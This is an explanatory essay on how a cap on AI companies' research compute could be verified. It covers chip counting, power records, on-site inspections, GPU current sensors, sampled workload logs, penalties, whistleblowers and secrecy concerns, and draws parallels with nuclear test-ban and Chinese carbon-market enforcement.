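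Scher and colleagues would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, power monitoring, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would then move the chips into monitored facilities. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan on a similar scale, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. (Larsen and Dean hope the year gained from their research cap would be used to prepare for a plan like this.) Over ten years, most chips hidden at the start would wear out or become obsolete, so tracking new production would become increasingly important.

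Power records provide a check that doesn't depend on the chip trade. Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts, and each H100 needs about 1,400 watts once servers, networking and cooling are included, so the site has power for about 100,000 chips. If each chip could need anywhere from 1,200 to 1,600 watts, the number of chips could be between 87,500 and 117,000. The check would expose a company that declared 60,000 chips, but not one that hid 6% of its chips. It works better against overstatement, because a company can't have run more chips last year than its sites had power for.

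### Site inspections

Inspectors on site can count chips, read their serial numbers and test whether they perform as declared. According to the United Nations report, they could examine operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. This is routine work at declared sites, but it is unclear how many surprise visits a government will accept at undeclared ones.

In 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

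The choice between three and seven visits mattered less than good intelligence. Suppose there are 50 suspicious buildings and one contains a secret cluster. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 6% chance of finding it, and visiting seven raises the chance to 14%. If intelligence narrows the list to ten buildings, the chances rise to 30% and 70%. Satellite images and power records would probably help an AI agreement more by shortening this list than by serving as proof.

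Inspectors could also leave sensors behind. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When the operator alternated training with declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

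This is impressive for a sensor that needs no access to the chip's software. But at the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a second test before acting on any alarm. The rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single false alarm. A limit on research would require more than separating training from inference, since much research now consists of inference.

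Kimpson also found that the monitor depends on its own baseline, a recording of permitted work. If the operator left idling out of the recording, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time, so the fault was obvious. If the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising false alarms on permitted work that would expose the fault. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording or make their own on a chip they control.

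### Sampling and workload logs

After counting a company's chips, inspectors still have to learn what the chips did. For inference, the job logs that Larsen and Dean propose would record which model was running and whether customer traffic feeds into training. The company would keep transcripts unless a customer's contract forbids it. The published disclosure would include the auditor's unresolved discrepancies, an estimate of the error rate, and the 30 or so projects sampled from outside the capability category.

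The company would draw those projects at random in proportion to compute. If a fraction f of the sampled category is really capability research, the chance that n draws include at least one mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Mislabelled share | One disclosure (30 projects) | One year (26 disclosures, 780 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | over 99% |
| 5% | 79% | nearly certain |
| 10% | 96% | nearly certain |

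Repeated small samples are likely to catch mislabelling, provided the readers can recognise capability research. If they recognise it only a fifth of the time, the chance of catching a 1% mislabelling within a year falls to 79%. A public description written by the company may well be that hard to judge, which is a reason to let auditors see the code and interview the researchers.

However, sampling tests only whether the logged jobs are correct, so it can't find a job that the company left out. Auditors can't rely on the chips to reveal the omission either. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that even an H100 has no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Auditors therefore have to compare the total hours in the log with the number of chips and with outside measurements of power. A company with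 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and its log has to account for all of them, including idle time.

That comparison checks the total but not the labels, and China's carbon market shows how people can cheat on other figures when the total is easy to check. The market opened in 2021 and covered more than 2,000 power companies. Coal purchases leave invoices, so a plant can't easily lie about how many tonnes it burned. But its emissions also depend on the coal's carbon content, which laboratories measure from samples. In March 2022, the environment ministry accused four consulting and verification firms of offences that included forging test reports, doctoring coal samples and careless verification. The laboratory, the consultant and the plant could all gain from a low result.

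The ministry's own rules had made forgery attractive. A plant without valid tests had to use a default of 33.56 tonnes of carbon per terajoule of coal energy, well above most test results, so missing paperwork could cost a great deal of money. The ministry cut the default to 30.85 in 2022. An AI regulator that treated every unexplained chip-hour as capability research would also have to decide how harsh to make its default. The rule would give companies a reason to keep good logs, but also a reason to invent entries if the default were too harsh. The label on each job and the ratio that converts one chip into another are the AI equivalents of carbon content. Auditors should concentrate on these, and a company shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss its auditors.

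### What a 6% error does to a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The audit is still a proposal, so this estimate has not been tested against a company trying to cheat. They also write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

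Their summary of the claim doesn't specify what the 6% is a percentage of. If the error is relative, a company that reports a research share of 15% may really have a share of 15.9% (15 × 1.06). If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, the true share may be 21%. The table assumes that the company used 66% of its compute for research before the cap and that its total compute doubles every six months. The last column uses Gan's model, in which research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

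| Error | True research share | Research compute above the limit | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0% | 9.3 months |
| 6% relative | 15.9% | 6% | 8.9 months |
| 6 percentage points | 21% | 40% | 7.0 months |

An error of 6 percentage points reduces the cap's effect by about a quarter. In Lab B, which has 540 units in total, the error would hide about 32 units of research a year, less than half of what a frontier training run uses. Either way, the cap would still be worth having.

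To be sure that true research stays below 15%, the regulator could set the reported limit lower. On the relative reading, 14.2% is enough. On the percentage-point reading, the limit has to be 9%, which cuts the research an honest company is allowed by two-fifths. Leaving the limit at 15% spares companies that cut, but true research could then exceed 15%.

The same error matters more when a reduction is measured from a historical share, because it can affect both the baseline and the present figure. Suppose a company's research share stays at 60%. With an error of 6 percentage points each way, the company could report 66% for the baseline and 54% for the present, an apparent cut of 18%. If the error is instead 6% of the share, it could report 63.6% and 56.4%, an apparent cut of 11%. The error for a past year would probably be larger still, since companies didn't keep the proposed logs then.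 A cap on the present share avoids the baseline error, which is a strong practical argument for it.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what logs and sensors miss. A large company would probably need help from engineers, finance staff and data-centre operators to make a false disclosure, and any of them might reveal it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that interviewing potential whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties for cheating were harsh, though they would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee.

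Rewards could strengthen the protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Under the same rule, a whistleblower would receive at least $100 million from a $1 billion fine, which should outweigh most employees' loyalty and stock options. Rewards work against a company in a country with independent courts, but much less well against a government that hides chips in a military facility, where the people who know could go to prison for speaking.

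Whistleblowers also can't report what they don't recognise as wrong. Larsen and Dean worry that a company could drift into misclassifying research without anyone deliberately lying, and that staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Larsen and Dean would have the disclosure state that neither is happening, which gives a chief executive who has to sign it a reason to find out first whether that is true.

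### Penalties and corrections

Suppose Lab B declares 600 units for 2026 when it used 540. After a 30% cut, its limit is 42 units too high. At the earlier allowance price of $5,000, this is worth $210 million a year, or $1.05 billion over five years. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and F the fine, and a company that is caught also loses the whole gain, cheating doesn't pay when

F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p.

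With an even chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $1.05 billion. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed $9.45 billion.

Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that companies must publish under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which would deter Lab B only if the chance of detection were above 99.9%. They want to move the disclosure as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports, where executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false statements.

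China has made a similar change to the penalties in its carbon market. When the market opened, the maximum fine for a false emissions report was 30,000 yuan, less than $5,000. Since May 2024, the authorities can confiscate the illegal gain and add a fine of five to ten times that amount. Even with the lowest fine, cheating becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of detection reaches about 17%, whatever the size of the company. A multiple of the gain is also a better penalty for AI, because a fixed sum that would ruin Lab C might be a minor expense for Lab B.

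The regulator also has to correct the baseline, or the company keeps the benefit after paying the fine. If the regulator discovers the false figure after two years, it should return Lab B's limit to 378 and subtract the 84 units the lab overused from later limits. Subtracting them all at once would leave the lab with 294 units for the next year. Such a sudden cut might hurt customers, so the regulator could spread the deduction over several years and charge interest.

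Companies will make some honest mistakes when they reconstruct figures for 2025 or 2026, and these need gentler treatment than deliberate misreporting. Letting companies correct their declarations without penalty for a set period would reveal many of the errors. Upward corrections should require stronger evidence than downward ones, since a company facing a percentage cut gains from a higher baseline.

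### The secrecy objection

Governments and companies may refuse such inspections because they reveal more than compliance. The cluster that trains a commercial model may also serve an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks how chips are connected and how busy they are can learn how fast a country could mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory runs its experiments. War on the Rocks contrasts missile silos, which outsiders can count from above, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons. AI data centres lie somewhere in between because they are easy to see but hard to interpret from outside.

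One reply is that inspectors need only a narrow answer. **A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification** proposes an isolated audit environment that takes in data from taps on the company's network and releases only a disclosure in a format both sides agreed beforehand. So that neither side has to trust the other's digital equipment, they would repeat the calculations on separate machines, compare the results and physically guard the system. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, would replace the repeated calculations if they become practical at this scale.

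Human inspectors can work under similar limits through managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment and the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this during short-notice inspections, but no country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so the convention offers little evidence of how managed access works in a real dispute.

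War on the Rocks doubts that giving inspectors only narrow answers will limit what they learn. A series of individually harmless totals may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, hiring and publications. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from the stored data. Better analysis therefore improves detection but also exposes more sensitive information. The essay calls for a design that lets the inspected country confirm what inspectors collected and kept, but describes it as a conjecture that this can work against a determined state.

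The objection is much weaker within one country, because financial auditors and tax officials already see commercial secrets and face punishment for leaking them. Lifland would like companies to publish their allocations but considers confidential verification by auditors sufficient for most purposes. Scher and colleagues accept that verification between rival countries may leak sensitive information, but argue that racing to superintelligence is worse. That argument will persuade only governments that already share their view of the danger.

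The technical tools aren't ready either, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author warns that he is not an expert. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let them reopen. A treaty that only cut research to a fixed share would need those tools from its first day, because the chips would still be running and inspectors would have to know what they were being used for.
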